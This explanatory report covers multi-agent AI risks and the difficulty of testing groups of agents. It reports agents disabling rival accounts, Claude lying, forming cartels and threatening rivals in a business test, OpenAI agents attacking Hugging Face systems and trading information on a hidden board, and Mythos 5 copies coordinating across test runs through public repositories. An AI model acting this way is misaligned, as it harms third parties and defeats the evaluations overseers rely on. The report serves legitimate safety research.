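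*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' web summary of the report, describes how an error can spread between agents. In a public experiment, one agent invented a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it should hold 93 contacts. The other agents concluded that the list had existed and was now damaged. The whole group then tried to recover it, even though people kept telling them that it had never existed.

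One suggested remedy is to have agents pass each other forms with fixed fields instead of free text. This also makes it easier for a stage to return exactly the same output after a small change to its input. When the output is the same, the change does not affect later deterministic stages, by Maloyan's lemma.

Testing a whole system takes many runs. Ten agents, each with five possible states, have nearly ten million joint states, and testers have to repeat each run because agents act partly at random. Agents also adapt to one another, and the membership of a group may change after the test. Reid and colleagues conclude that current methods rely on simplified simulations, so what developers test differs widely from what happens in use.

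Developers have started to run such experiments themselves. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) concerns groups of agents in shared software projects and markets. The news article *When AI Agents Clash* describes one of its experiments, in which three Claude agents worked on the same software with incompatible instructions, unaware of each other. They took one another's changes for deliberate obstruction and escalated, for example by disabling rival accounts. *New Report*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's introduction to its 2025 study of multi-agent risks, classes failures caused by differing goals as conflict, separate from miscoordination and collusion.

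Grouping agents does not always change the result. In another Anthropic experiment, coordinated agents found about as many software flaws as separate agents that processed the same amount of text, according to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 article for the same foundation.

Tests of groups of agents were still rare in system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's test results. Anderson found only some basic tests in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 and a test called Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses. In that test, Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals after Anthropic trained it for business tasks and to withstand hostile agents. These behaviours disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8.

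Many academic tests of groups also lack the comparison needed to show that the group caused a failure. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 studies and benchmarks on multi-agent security. In 21 of them, testers could have run the same attack against a single agent, but they did so in only 6. Group membership was fixed in 42 of the 44, so those 42 provide little evidence about systems that agents can join or leave.

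Real incidents are even harder to interpret. In 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation attacked systems at the company Hugging Face and shared information on a hidden message board. Anderson suspects that being in a group made the agents behave worse, but adds that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. The incident is therefore not a clear example of safe agents becoming unsafe when combined. People can also deliberately misuse combinations of models that are each safe on their own.

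Anderson reports that, during evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. Such runs are not independent, so even a long series without a failure may be weak evidence that the failure rate is low.
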